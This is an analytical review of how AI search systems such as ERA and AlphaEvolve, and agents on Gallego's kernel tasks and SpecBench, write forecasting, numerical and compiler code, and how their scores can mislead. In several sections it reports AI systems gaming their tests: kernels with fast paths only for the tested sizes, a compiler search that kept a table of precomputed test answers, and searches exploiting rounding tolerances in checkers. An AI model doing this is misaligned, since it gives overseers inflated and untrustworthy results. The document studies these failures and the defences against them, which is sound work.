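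| Actual admissions | WIS, cautious team | WIS, confident team |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 110 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 140 | 23.3 | 37.3 |

A team that makes confident forecasts scores better than a more cautious team when admissions change little, but worse when they jump. Over many weeks, a team gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes.

WIS is measured in admissions, so populous states and the weeks around a winter peak count far more in an average than small states and quiet weeks. If a team gives the same number for every quantile, the score is the size of its error. An average WIS of 26 is therefore as bad as single-number forecasts that miss by 26 patients on average.

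### Replaying the 2024–25 season

Aygün and colleagues tested ERA on the winter of 2024–25 after it had happened. They divided the season into 14 overlapping windows. In each window, ERA wrote 2,000 programs per search and scored them on forecasts from six consecutive weekly dates. The team then tested the program with the best validation score on the next few dates. They moved the window forward two weeks and searched again. The programs used only state populations and past admissions from August 2020 onward.

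Over the whole season, the forecasts had an average WIS of 26, about 10% lower than the ensemble's 29. ERA also did better than the ensemble in most of the 52 jurisdictions. The team chose each program by its validation score, so the 26 is not the best of many test results. The chosen programs still did well on later dates, although a search over 2,000 programs could easily have overfitted six weekly dates.

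The validation and test periods were not fully separate, however. In one window, the validation forecasts are dated 22 February to 29 March 2025, and the test forecasts are dated 5 to 19 April. A forecast dated 29 March also predicts the weeks ending 5, 12 and 19 April. ERA needed admissions data from the test period to score it, so a team working live on 5 April could not have chosen its model this way. Based on these dates, at least 6 of the 24 validation forecasts for each state predict weeks that the test forecasts also cover.

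This is leakage unless the researchers left those weeks out of the validation scores, which the paper does not mention. It would affect which program the search selects but not the training, because the training data ended before the validation dates. The same overlap occurs in all 14 windows. The team says it used the data available on 1 May, but the supplement lists test dates up to 31 May and does not explain where the later outcomes came from.

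### Fifty strategies and three weeks in April

The claim that 14 ERA models beat the ensemble comes from a separate, much shorter test, which used only forecasts dated 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. The ensemble's average WIS was 12.85. The program from ERA's season-long study scored 14.39, about 12% worse than the ensemble, and the best new program scored 11.63, about 9% better than the ensemble.

The team produced the new programs by giving ERA specific strategies to implement. Eight were short descriptions of models that other groups had submitted to the hub. The team then asked for a hybrid of every pair of these eight, and added ideas from Gemini Deep Research and AI co-scientist. The supplement's list of inspected programs shows how many strategies the team tried.

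| Source of the strategy | Tried | Beat the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrids of two submitted models | 28 | 10 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 10 | 2 |
| Submitted models, rewritten by ERA | 8 | 1 |
| AI co-scientist | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 14 |

The paper's abstract reports the 14 winners but not the 50 attempts or the length of the test. The main text counts 26 hybrids, but the methods section and the supplement count 28. With up to 2,000 programs per strategy, the winners came from a pool of roughly 100,000.

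A count of 14 winners is weak evidence by itself. If all 50 strategies had been as good as the ensemble, about 25 would have beaten it by chance. But 36 of them did not, and nine ERA programs did worse than the hub's simple baseline forecast, so the strategies clearly differed in quality. The count doesn't show whether the leaders were better than the ensemble or just lucky in April.

The test was too short to settle this. It included 624 forecasts, made on three dates for four weeks each in 52 jurisdictions, but these cover only six different weeks. A surprise in the week ending 19 April affects the forecasts from all three dates, and admissions in neighbouring states tend to rise and fall together. The average is also sensitive to a few large states. The best program's average lead of 1.22 points adds up to about 760 points over the 624 forecasts, and an improvement of 13 points per forecast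 in five states would be enough to produce that total.

The validation results are more encouraging. When a referee asked whether anyone could have predicted the success of the program with the best test score, the team replied that it had ranked second in validation. If validation and test ranks were unrelated, the winner would have had only a 4% chance of being in the top two of 50 in validation. The two periods were consecutive and shared some weeks, so a high rank in both is less surprising than the 4% figure suggests, but pure luck is still an unlikely explanation.

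As an estimate of future performance, 11.63 is still too optimistic because of selection bias: the team identified this program as the best after seeing the test scores. A health department choosing in advance would have taken the program that ranked first in validation, so that program's test score is the fairer number to compare with 12.85.

### What the winning programs do

The best program combines simple ideas from two parent models. CEPH-Rtrend_covid estimates how many people each infected person infects and uses that to project the epidemic forward. CMU-climate_baseline bases its forecast on what happened at the same time of year in earlier seasons. The historical averages keep the combined forecast plausible, and the estimate of current spread lets it respond to recent changes. Most of the successful hybrids included either the seasonal model or a simple statistical model of recent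 trends.

This is a sensible design, and a forecaster can explain why it should work, but it depends on COVID-19 following roughly the same seasonal pattern each year. A new variant that spread in an unusual month would be a distribution shift, and three weeks of April data cannot show how accurate the program's forecasts would be then.

The code for some other strategies does less than their labels suggest. Gemini Deep Research proposed combining genetic and wastewater data, but ERA's program for this idea made "mock API calls" instead of fetching real data. Another program simulated the external data it was supposed to use. Experts who read the code nevertheless judged that both programs followed their instructions. None of the four AI co-scientist programs fully followed its idea, so the success of the one that beat the ensemble is weak evidence for its idea. It is impossible to tell from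 a score alone whether a program used wastewater measurements or made them up and relied on past admissions.

### Revised data

Aygün and colleagues used admission figures as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the entire season. They acknowledge that this ignores how the figures may have differed on each forecast date. The teams behind the ensemble had to work with the figures available at the time, and first reports are often incomplete because some hospitals report late.

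Incomplete data for the latest week can make a growing epidemic look as if it has peaked. Suppose weekly admissions in a state are really 200, 220 and 242, a steady rise of 10%. If the first report for the latest week misses a tenth of the patients, a live forecaster sees 200, 220 and 218. Extending the latest percentage change gives a forecast of 216 for the next week. Someone who repeats the exercise after the count has been corrected to 242 forecasts 266. The second forecast is better because the data are more complete, even if the same program produced both.

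Revised data also affect the search. ERA never scored programs on incomplete recent figures, so correcting for them did not improve a program's score. A program without that correction could score very well on past data and then, in live use, treat reporting delays as falls in admissions.

The size of this advantage is unknown, but it could be measured by running the same programs on the figures as first published. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) made this kind of comparison for COVID-19, flu and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Its two models ran every week from May to October 2025 on the data then available, and the researchers later compared the results with an analysis of the complete season. They concluded that the live analyses had performed reasonably well but could be improved. Reporting delays vary between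 countries, so this is weak evidence of how much ERA gained in the United States.

The three-week test is weak evidence that revised data helped ERA in the season-long study. By 1 May, hospitals had had months to correct the winter figures but only a few weeks to correct those for April. ERA's advantage from revised data should therefore have been smaller in April, when the program from the season-long study lost to the ensemble. One short period cannot establish the cause. The team told the referees that it had picked the three weeks blindly and that they happened to be a poor stretch for this program.

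### Flat forecasts in quiet weeks

The referee who reviewed the COVID-19 work raised a different concern in the *Peer Review File*. In some phases of the epidemic, a program can improve its score considerably by "simply predicting a low constant value with low variance". The confident team in the earlier example benefits in the same way when admissions stay near 100. A low, constant forecast would score well while admissions stayed low and fail in the next wave, when hospitals most need a warning.

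The team replied with graphs of forecasts and actual admissions. One set compares the ensemble, the season-long program and the best hybrid in five jurisdictions, and another covers the whole season in a few representative places. The team says the graphs show that ERA's programs tracked changes in the trend better than the ensemble, including in volatile periods.

The referee found the graphs helpful but described them differently. For the April test, the referee thought the best hybrid's forecasts looked like straight lines, though very effective ones. The season-long program's forecasts looked fairly flat, with a small dip. The clearest advantage of ERA's programs was that their intervals were narrower and still usually contained the true value. Narrow intervals score well on WIS in calm periods, and April appears to have been calm, since the ensemble's average WIS was 12.85 in the test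 and 29 over the season.

ERA did find one trick of the kind the referee had in mind. When it rewrote CMU-climate_baseline, it added an adjustable "smoothing factor" that pulls the forecasts towards zero. The experts who inspected the code classed this as an innovation. The best hybrid has that model as a parent, although it is unclear from the inspection notes whether it kept the factor. The team had replaced missing admission figures with zeros so that programs would run without errors. If any of those gaps fell in the weeks used for scoring, a forecast of zero would have counted as correct.

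The referee's objection therefore weakens the April result more than it weakens the season average. The season included a winter wave, and weeks with high admissions contribute most to an average WIS, so a program that always predicted low numbers would have been very unlikely to reach 26. Separate scores for rising, peak and falling weeks would have addressed the objection more directly than graphs of selected states.

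### Live forecasts in the 2025–26 season

A prospective evaluation removes several of these doubts because teams submit their forecasts before the outcome exists. They cannot use later revisions to the data or choose a model by how well it fits the outcome, and the LLM cannot have read about the outcome in its training text.

In November 2025 Google began making weekly flu forecasts for every state, up to four weeks ahead. It joined the live COVID-19 forecasts late that year, as well as a recently launched hub for RSV. In April 2026 Google Research reported that its forecasts had been at or near the top of the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards since it joined. RSV has no public leaderboard, but the company said its forecasts did similarly well in internal analyses.

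Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) published a fuller account in May, *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. The system wrote a varied set of models for each disease, and the researchers combined them into an ensemble. They report that this ensemble "consistently matched or outperformed" the hub ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. RSV was a harder test because the system had little past data to use in its search.

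The method had changed since the retrospective study. In February 2026 the team told the referees that it no longer ran a new search every two weeks and instead looked for code that would work across regions and phases of an epidemic. The live results therefore support the general approach but do not directly confirm the earlier programs or the figure of 26.

The scoring had also changed. The published rankings use WIS on log-transformed admissions, so errors count by ratio instead of by number of patients. Suppose a program predicts no admissions in a small state that has 20, and is off by 5% in a large state that has 500. On the original scale, the penalties are 20 points for the small state and 25 for the large one. If the transformation is the logarithm of admissions plus one, they are about 3.0 and 0.05. The new scoring therefore heavily penalises programs that neglect small states or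 predict almost no admissions in quiet weeks.

Martinson and colleagues report that optimising distances on a log scale prevented reward hacking in controlled experiments on past data. However, a log scale gives less weight to the absolute size of a surge in a populous state, where hospitals need enough beds for the actual number of patients. The choice of scale may also change which program scores best.

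Both favourable accounts of the live season come from people involved in the project. Nicholas Reich, a biostatistician at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, runs the two leaderboards, consults for Google's project, co-authored the May paper and had commented on the manuscript of the ERA paper. This involvement matters less than it would with a subjective grade, because WIS is a fixed formula and CDC keeps the flu submissions in a public repository, where anyone can rescore them. But whoever runs a leaderboard decides which scale to use, which weeks to include and how to treat teams that joined late.

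CDC's public reporting does not settle the ranking. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* (2026), dated 27 May, covers the share of emergency visits due to flu, not hospital admissions. It gives no accuracy scores for individual teams, and Google is not among the seven groups that contributed that week. It warns that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes, and that accuracy had fallen during such changes that season. A better model would be most valuable in weeks of rapid change, so an independent end-of-season evaluation should score those weeks separately, on both the original and the log scale.

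Even with that gap, the live forecasts are much better evidence than the retrospective study. They cover three diseases over several months, and the researchers could not change a forecast after submitting it. If the hub ensembles include Google's forecasts, as CDC's flu ensembles include all eligible submissions, Google's forecasts were partly being compared with themselves, which would make their lead look smaller. The main limitation is that the live forecasts cover only one winter, and the next may bring a new variant or a change in how hospitals report.

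### GIFT-Eval: a leaderboard frozen in May 2025

ERA also competed on GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark with 28 datasets from seven fields. The time between measurements ranges from seconds to years. The main score compares a program's average error with that of a *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the last cycle. For instance, it might predict that next Monday will be like last Monday. The seasonal naive forecast scores 1, and lower scores are better.

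Aygün and colleagues tried two approaches. In the first, ERA wrote a separate program for each forecasting task. The 28 datasets yield 97 tasks, and ERA searched through 300 programs for each of 92. The other five were too large, so the team used the naive forecast's score for them, which made the overall result slightly worse. In the second, ERA had to write one general program for all 97 tasks using only basic software libraries.

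| Entry on the leaderboard of 18 May 2025 | Score |
|---|---|
| ERA, separate programs | 0.671 |
| TTM-R2, fine-tuned | 0.679 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 0.680 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.692 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base version | 0.725 |
| ERA, one general program | 0.734 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small version | 0.738 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 1.000 |

The separate programs took first place by about 1%. They had an advantage because ERA searched for a program suited to each task, while most of their rivals are foundation models, trained in advance on many time series so that users can apply them to new ones. The general program is closer to what the foundation models offer, and four published models beat it. Its result is still impressive for a set of simple rules that a person can read.

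The general program breaks a series into parts, such as a trend and a weekly or yearly cycle, and predicts each one. It has eight preset configurations and uses validation data to pick one for each task. The team developed it over several searches, and its score improved from 0.82 to 0.77 after they allowed more configurations and advised ERA to use a library of public holidays. A final search brought it to 0.734, which is the test score on the leaderboard. If the earlier two were also test scores, the researchers saw test results between searches and could have adapted to them, even though ERA itself saw only validation scores.

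One preset has a feature that marks public holidays in the United States, Germany, China, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The feature captures a real pattern, since holidays affect electricity use and sales, but the fixed list of countries suits a particular collection of datasets. It would not help a shop in Brazil or India, and German holidays would only add noise to that shop's data. More test data from the same 28 datasets would not reveal the problem, because the same countries would appear again. The damage is limited, since the program can choose another preset and a user can edit the list.

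#### The dispute over "state of the art"

GIFT-Eval's maintainers made major corrections to its data and scoring on 24 July 2025, soon after ERA's experiments. On 25 August they also redefined which models count as "zero-shot" (not trained on the task), because test data had leaked into the training data of many foundation models. ERA's programs did not use that training data. The leak may have inflated the scores of ERA's rivals, so in this respect the old leaderboard could understate how well ERA did against them.

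A referee objected to the manuscript's claim that ERA had produced state-of-the-art forecasting software. The comparison left out several strong newer systems, including TiRex, Toto and TimeCopilot. It also covered only single-number forecasts, although the field normally scores probabilistic forecasts too. The usual measure for these is the *continuous ranked probability score*, which WIS approximates with a limited set of quantiles.

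The team defended the frozen leaderboard as a stable basis for comparison. It argued that repeating the search with a newer LLM would be risky because the LLM might have been trained on the benchmark's data or published solutions. It added that rankings by the probability score and by ordinary error were nearly identical on the current leaderboard.

The concern about newer LLMs is reasonable, but it does not explain why the team could not rescore its existing programs. ERA had already written them, so running them on the corrected data would not have involved an LLM. The new scores would have shown whether the 1% lead remained after the corrections.

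The referee did not accept the reply and would not recommend publication while the claim remained. The team then removed the claim, though in its reply to the referee it still maintained that the separate programs might be the best available. The published abstract describes the result as "a novel rule-based construction for time series forecasting", which the evidence supports.

### Undisclosed entries on a leaderboard

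A frozen leaderboard at least shows every competitor's result on the same date, but on a live one a company can distort the ranking by testing many versions in private and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could test several private variants before a release and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models.

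If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above their true level. A company that publishes only that score gains a lead by luck, and readers cannot correct for it without knowing how many variants there were. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also develops chatbots. The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the analysis, but the statistical point does not depend on that dispute.

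Forecast hubs are less vulnerable because they score forecasts against new outcomes each week. A team may test thousands of programs on past data and submit only the best one, or an ensemble of several as Google did, and the live score is still a fair test of what it submitted. The problem returns if a team enters several models under different names and later advertises whichever did best. A team that claims to top a leaderboard should therefore report how many models it entered and when it entered each one.

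## Numerical and high-performance code: programs fitted to the tests that score them

The speed of a program is easier to measure than the quality of a forecast. Repeated runs take almost the same time, so luck has little effect on the score. But a program that an AI system has optimised for speed may be fast only in the cases used to time it. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied 53 programs that LLMs had made faster and found that 16 (30%) lost the improvement when the settings of the problem changed.

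### Fast kernels that fail on new settings

The programs were *kernels*, short routines that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor. Gallego used two collections of tasks written in Metal, Apple's language for such processors. Metal-Sci has 10 tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating fluids and computing Fourier transforms, and Metal-ZK has 12 from cryptography. Each task comes with a working kernel for the LLM to improve.

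The search was simpler than ERA's. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 rewrote the current best kernel 10 to 15 times, and a new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. The software timed each version on about three *configurations*, or choices of settings such as grid size. The score was the average speed as a fraction of what the hardware could sustain, and any wrong output reduced it to zero. After the last round, Gallego ran the winner once on a *held-out configuration*, one not used in the search. The task descriptions required kernels to work in general.

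In 53 of 65 searches, the winner was at least 5% faster than the original kernel on the tested configurations. Of these winners, 37 were also faster on the held-out one, sometimes by a wide margin. In one cryptographic task, successful kernels ran 4.8 to 27 times as fast even when the held-out test changed the number system. The other 16 varied a great deal:

- Two gave wrong answers.
- Two ran at about a quarter and a third of the original speed.
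- Eight were 3% to 12% slower than the original.
- Four were about as fast as the original.

The 30% figure therefore includes many small losses as well as a few serious failures. If the searches were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 43%.

Gallego traced the failures to a few mechanisms and gave each a grade. The table shows one example of each, with speeds as multiples of the original kernel's speed.

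| How the kernel fitted the test | Task and LLM | Tested configurations | Held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast code for the tested settings only | Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 |
| An error in code that the tests never ran | Cryptographic lookup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong answer |
| Special code for a held-out setting named in the task | Keccak hash function, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 |
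| A strategy that suits only the tested data | Sums on an elliptic curve, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |

Nine of the 16 kernels had fast code only for the tested settings. Typically, the kernel checks the size of the problem, runs tuned code if that size is one of those tested, and otherwise runs slower general code. One task description prohibited writing the settings into the program. The winning kernel met this rule by reading the setting while it ran and choosing its code accordingly.

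A kernel can have the same fault without any such check, in which case searching the code for suspicious conditions won't reveal it. Opus 4.7 sped up a multiplication routine that the tested configurations used three times per thread. The held-out configuration used it 15 times, which overflowed the processor's fastest storage and cut the speed to about a third of the original.

Two kernels had errors in code that the tests never ran. In one, a constant was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion, but only in the arithmetic for the held-out number system. Three kernels relied on a strategy that suited the tested data. In the elliptic-curve task, the program sorts numbers into buckets. The test data spread them evenly, but the held-out data put about 38% into a single bucket, and the strategy lost almost all its advantage.

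The last two of the 16 were harmless. The held-out configuration was already running close to the hardware's limit, so no kernel could have made it much faster.

### Gaming or ordinary overfitting?

Gallego counts a kernel as gamed if its behaviour depends on which configuration it is running, and as overfitted if it merely uses a method that suits the tested data. None of the LLMs were told to game the test, so "gamed" describes the code and implies no motive. An LLM auditor assigned the grades from a fixed list of criteria, and had to support each grade with a specific piece of code or measurements showing that the hardware was at its limit.

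A second LLM auditor graded 21 kernels without seeing the first auditor's grades. The two auditors agreed on 15 kernels, or 18 if the grades are reduced to gamed or benign, so the overall pattern is fairly reliable but the exact counts are not. Errors in untested code are especially hard to classify. Gallego counts them as gaming, but they could equally be ordinary bugs that survived because they did not affect the score.

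The distinction is still useful because the two faults need different tests. Testing a kernel on an unexpected problem size can expose special code for the usual sizes, but it may miss a strategy that depends on evenly spread data. Exposing that strategy requires data with a different distribution.

Gallego also repeated three of the searches with Opus 4.7. One gave almost the same result as before, and one no longer produced a faster kernel. The third again produced a kernel about 11% slower than the original on the held-out configuration, but this time because it handled a different part of the arithmetic inefficiently. Three repeats are limited evidence, but they suggest that selecting for the score can produce the same weakness through different code.

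### Choosing a held-out configuration

Three of the Metal-ZK task descriptions mistakenly named the held-out configuration. Four winning kernels contained special code for that configuration and passed. The 30% failure rate therefore excludes some kernels that were fitted to the test.

To measure the effect of the leak, Gallego repeated these three tasks with all three LLMs, once with the original description and once with the held-out setting removed from it. When the description disclosed the setting, four of the nine winning programs had special code for it. When the setting was removed, the winners in those four cases had no such code. This is fairly good evidence that the disclosure caused the special code.

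The evidence that the leak also inflated held-out scores is weaker. In a task based on the Kyber encryption standard, GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it, a difference Gallego attributes to the leak. But the other two LLMs did better without the disclosure. Opus 4.7 went from a wrong answer to 2.29 times the original speed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0.54 to 2.17 times. With only one search per condition, chance differences between searches could explain all three changes.

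Hiding a setting does not help if an LLM can guess it. In another task, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for the held-out length without seeing it, probably because a published standard uses that length. The guess did no harm because this kernel was equally fast at every length it covered. But a kernel that was slower at untested lengths could have passed the same test.

A theorem in the paper makes the idea of guessability precise. Suppose the tester draws *N* configurations at random, and no single configuration has a probability above *μ*. A program contains special code for at most *L* of them, and its score on a configuration can differ from a baseline by at most *σ*. The expected difference between its measured score and its true average is then at most

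2*σL*√(*μ*/*N*)

With 2,048 tests, 128 special cases and 100,000 equally likely problem sizes, the limit is 0.018*σ*. If there were only 128 equally likely settings, a program could have a special case for each one. In simulations of that situation, an attack that learns only which of two programs scored higher inflates the score by about 0.14*σ*.

The theorem does not apply to code that treats a whole range of sizes differently, or to a strategy that suits only the tested data. But it supports the simple precaution of testing unexpected sizes. Grids of 192 and 1,536 exposed several of the faulty kernels because the LLMs had written them for powers of two.

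The held-out test also has to measure speed as well as correctness. Eight of the nine kernels with fast code for the tested settings gave correct answers on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original, so a correctness check alone would have passed them. Gallego had argued in *Metal-Sci* (2026), an earlier paper on the scientific tasks, that one held-out run at the end provides oversight with little extra computation. A statistical guarantee would take many more runs. A counting argument like the one behind the Ladder implies that a 10-round search would need about 530 random configurations to guarantee a score to within a tenth of its scale, even if the LLM learned only whether each kernel beat the last, and about 67,000 if it saw the exact speeds, as in this study.

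### SpecBench: features that work only separately

Tests of larger programs have a similar weakness, because they often check each feature separately while users combine them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Held-out tests combined the features. For example, a database task has visible tests for joining tables and for grouping rows, and a held-out test that does both in one query.

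Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed a large share of the held-out ones. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be larger for bigger programs, measured by the length of a reference solution. In the paper's main text, the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. The abstract gives 28 points and does not mention that this describes the worst cases. The relationship is also loose (R² = 0.21). The worst-case gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and reached 100 points above 25,000 lines.

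The clearest case of score exploitation came from a search for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. An agent computed the right outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search discarded the real compiler because the table had a higher score.

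Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but did not share the information they needed to work together. Zhao and colleagues define the whole gap as "reward hacking", which is too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so code from an honest but limited programmer would also show a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits gaming.

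An experiment with better visible tests suggests that both explanations are partly right. When the researchers added tests of combined features, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could evidently do more than the original tests required. On the C compiler task, however, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The figures are also imprecise for tasks with few held-out tests. The SQL task has only 11, so each counts for 9 points.

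The researchers also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and checked against a standard collection of more than 900 C programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted programs it should have rejected as invalid. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so it could not reveal this problem. This was a real gap in the compiler's abilities, but it would be misleading to call it a hack.

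#### More search, more divergence

In an earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, agents optimised the speed of single graphics kernels in 43 tasks. The researchers then measured whether those kernels sped up the training of a complete neural network. In 73.8% of cases the kernel was faster on its own but did not speed up training. The difference between the success rates for single kernels and for training grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of search to 57.8 after 100.

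Some of this has an innocent explanation. If a kernel takes 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, which timing noise can easily hide. The study counted every measured speed-up of 1.0 or less as reward hacking, so it would have included some real but tiny improvements. The figures are better evidence that one kernel's speed is a poor proxy for training speed than that the agents were cheating.

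Asking the LLM to review its own work for signs of gaming had mixed results. When every new record triggered a review, the rate of gaming fell from 78.5% to 59.1% in the kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of 10 algorithm-design problems.

### ERA's integrals: a method for one kind of problem

ERA's integration program, by contrast, came within 3% of the right answer on 17 of 19 held-out integrals. Its approach has a clear mathematical basis, which makes it possible to say where it should work.

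One example is the integral of sin(*x*)/*x* from zero to infinity, which equals π/2, or about 1.571. The curve crosses zero at every multiple of π, so the areas between crossings are alternately positive and negative. Their first five running totals are 1.852, 1.418, 1.675, 1.492 and 1.634, which alternate above and below the true value. Euler's transformation amounts to averaging neighbouring totals, then averaging the averages, until one number is left. Here the result is 1.573, an error of 0.2%, compared with 4% for the last running total.

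The averaging works because successive errors have opposite signs. For 1/(1 + *x*)², which never changes sign, the running totals approach the true answer of 1 from below. If the range is cut at the same points, the fifth total is 0.940, and repeated averaging gives 0.892, which is less accurate. A program can avoid this by using the transformation only when the pieces alternate in sign. The held-out integrals all oscillate, so they could not test whether ERA's program makes that choice correctly.

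Even for similar integrals, 17 successes out of 19 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 67% to 99%. A stronger test would have included held-out configurations in Gallego's sense, such as integrals that do not oscillate or that oscillate ever faster.

The score also gave ERA little reward for high precision. With natural logarithms, reducing an error from 100% to 3% raises the score by 0.66, but reducing it from 3% to zero adds only 0.03. The standard routine quad() has a default error tolerance of around one part in 100 million. Anyone who needs that precision would have to retest the program with a stricter score.

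### Loose checks in mathematical search

ERA wrote code to integrate fixed functions. In some mathematical problems, the AI system instead chooses the function, and fixed code integrates it. A search can then improve its score by finding functions that the fixed code integrates wrongly.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the code that checked its answers. The researchers applied the system to 67 mathematical problems, usually to find an object with some extreme property, such as the densest arrangement of shapes. It matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several.

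In the first problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that maximised a certain ratio of integrals. It kept proposing highly irregular functions with impossibly high scores. A numerical integrator samples a function at a limited number of points and estimates the rest, so its result can be wrong when the function behaves unusually at those points. Mathematicians had already proved that the true ratio cannot exceed 0.411, so any higher score had to be an error, but few scientific problems have a known limit against which to check scores.

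Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The integrals in this problem can then be calculated exactly from the step heights, which leaves no gaps between sample points to exploit. The same restriction worked well on related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved several published bounds.

Rounding creates another kind of loophole. Computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so they calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as slightly different from 0.3. Code that tests whether two lengths are equal must therefore allow a small difference, and a search can exploit that allowance. In the blog post *math discovery at scale*, Tao gives the example of an open problem where AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first version of the checker accepted distances that were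 only approximately equal.

If several corners of a polygon are almost in the same place, they are almost the same distance from any other corner. The researchers stopped AlphaEvolve from exploiting this by dividing the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that crowding the corners together made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but none with four, so the problem remained open.

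A surprising score is sometimes correct. In a problem about polynomials, the researchers thought they knew the full set of values for which an inequality holds, and used AlphaEvolve to confirm it. Its results suggested a slightly larger set. When the researchers examined the polynomials it had used, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of their own assumptions. They proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

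### How exact checks close the loopholes

*Rational arithmetic* avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction of two whole numbers. One tenth plus two tenths is then exactly three tenths, and the checker needs no tolerance. But the calculations are slow because the whole numbers can become very long. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues used both a fast checker with ordinary rounding and a slower one with rational arithmetic.

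A common compromise is to search with a fast check and verify the best solution exactly. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) takes this approach to the exponent, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. Each optimisation run took about five hours. The researchers then rounded the solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. Logarithms are rarely fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the requirement harder to meet. A solution that passes this stricter test must also satisfy the true requirement.

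This certainty can make a result look slightly worse. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, AlphaEvolve searched for the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. The researchers estimate the volume of its best shape at 1.84 but can guarantee only 1.81. Even the guaranteed volume is above the estimated 1.77 for the better of two earlier shapes.

An exact final check protects the published result, but a flaw in the fast check can still make the search use its whole computing budget on candidates that the exact check then rejects. A related problem arose during the development of *NeuralCert* (2026), a system for certifying extreme mathematical constructions. Most of its recorded faults were silent disagreements between the fast and exact calculations, which appeared only in larger or more difficult cases. In one early version, numerical noise corrupted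 the choice of candidate, and the exact stage certified a worthless one even though its arithmetic was sound.

Exact scoring also does not guarantee that a program works in general. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that covers a square grid of any size with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one cell empty in every row and column. They scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 36. The checker counted tiles, so there was no rounding to exploit. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for every perfect square but performed inconsistently on other sizes. Gallego's kernels failed on untested sizes for the same reason.

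### Computer-checked proofs

A proof can cover every case at once. A *proof checker* such as Lean verifies that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic. The score is either accepted or rejected, and it matches the goal very closely because an accepted proof establishes the statement it was written for. Selection bias disappears too, because a proof found after a million failed attempts is as valid as one found on the first try.

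Georgiev and colleagues used this approach for Kakeya sets, collections of points that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve looked for small sets in three-dimensional grids based on prime numbers, but could test only a limited number of primes. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the size of one construction and proved it for an infinite family of primes. A third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked them by hand.

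The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but leaves out the word "prime" in the formal version. A search will quickly find a valid but worthless proof. Real mistakes can be harder to see. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing by zero, so a familiar formula may not have its usual meaning. The proof checker would still accept a proof of the wrong statement, so an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs would benefit from any such mistake. People therefore need to read the statement and its definitions carefully, even if nobody reads the proof.

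Checking the same statement twice does not remove this risk. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) presents a counterexample about the long-run behaviour of AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. The researchers checked it with exact arithmetic in two algebra programs, which protects against bugs in either one, but they warn that a mistake in the mathematical specification would affect both. To make such a mistake easier to find, they list each of the 16 computed statements next to the proof step that uses it.

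Lean has checked all 46 of Gallego's theorems, taking two standard inequalities as given. But the theorems assume that the tester draws configurations at random, while the kernel searches used a fixed set of about three. Gallego explains that a fixed set makes the test even easier to fit, so the theorem on hard-to-guess settings can guide the design of better tests but gives no guarantee for the kernels in the study.

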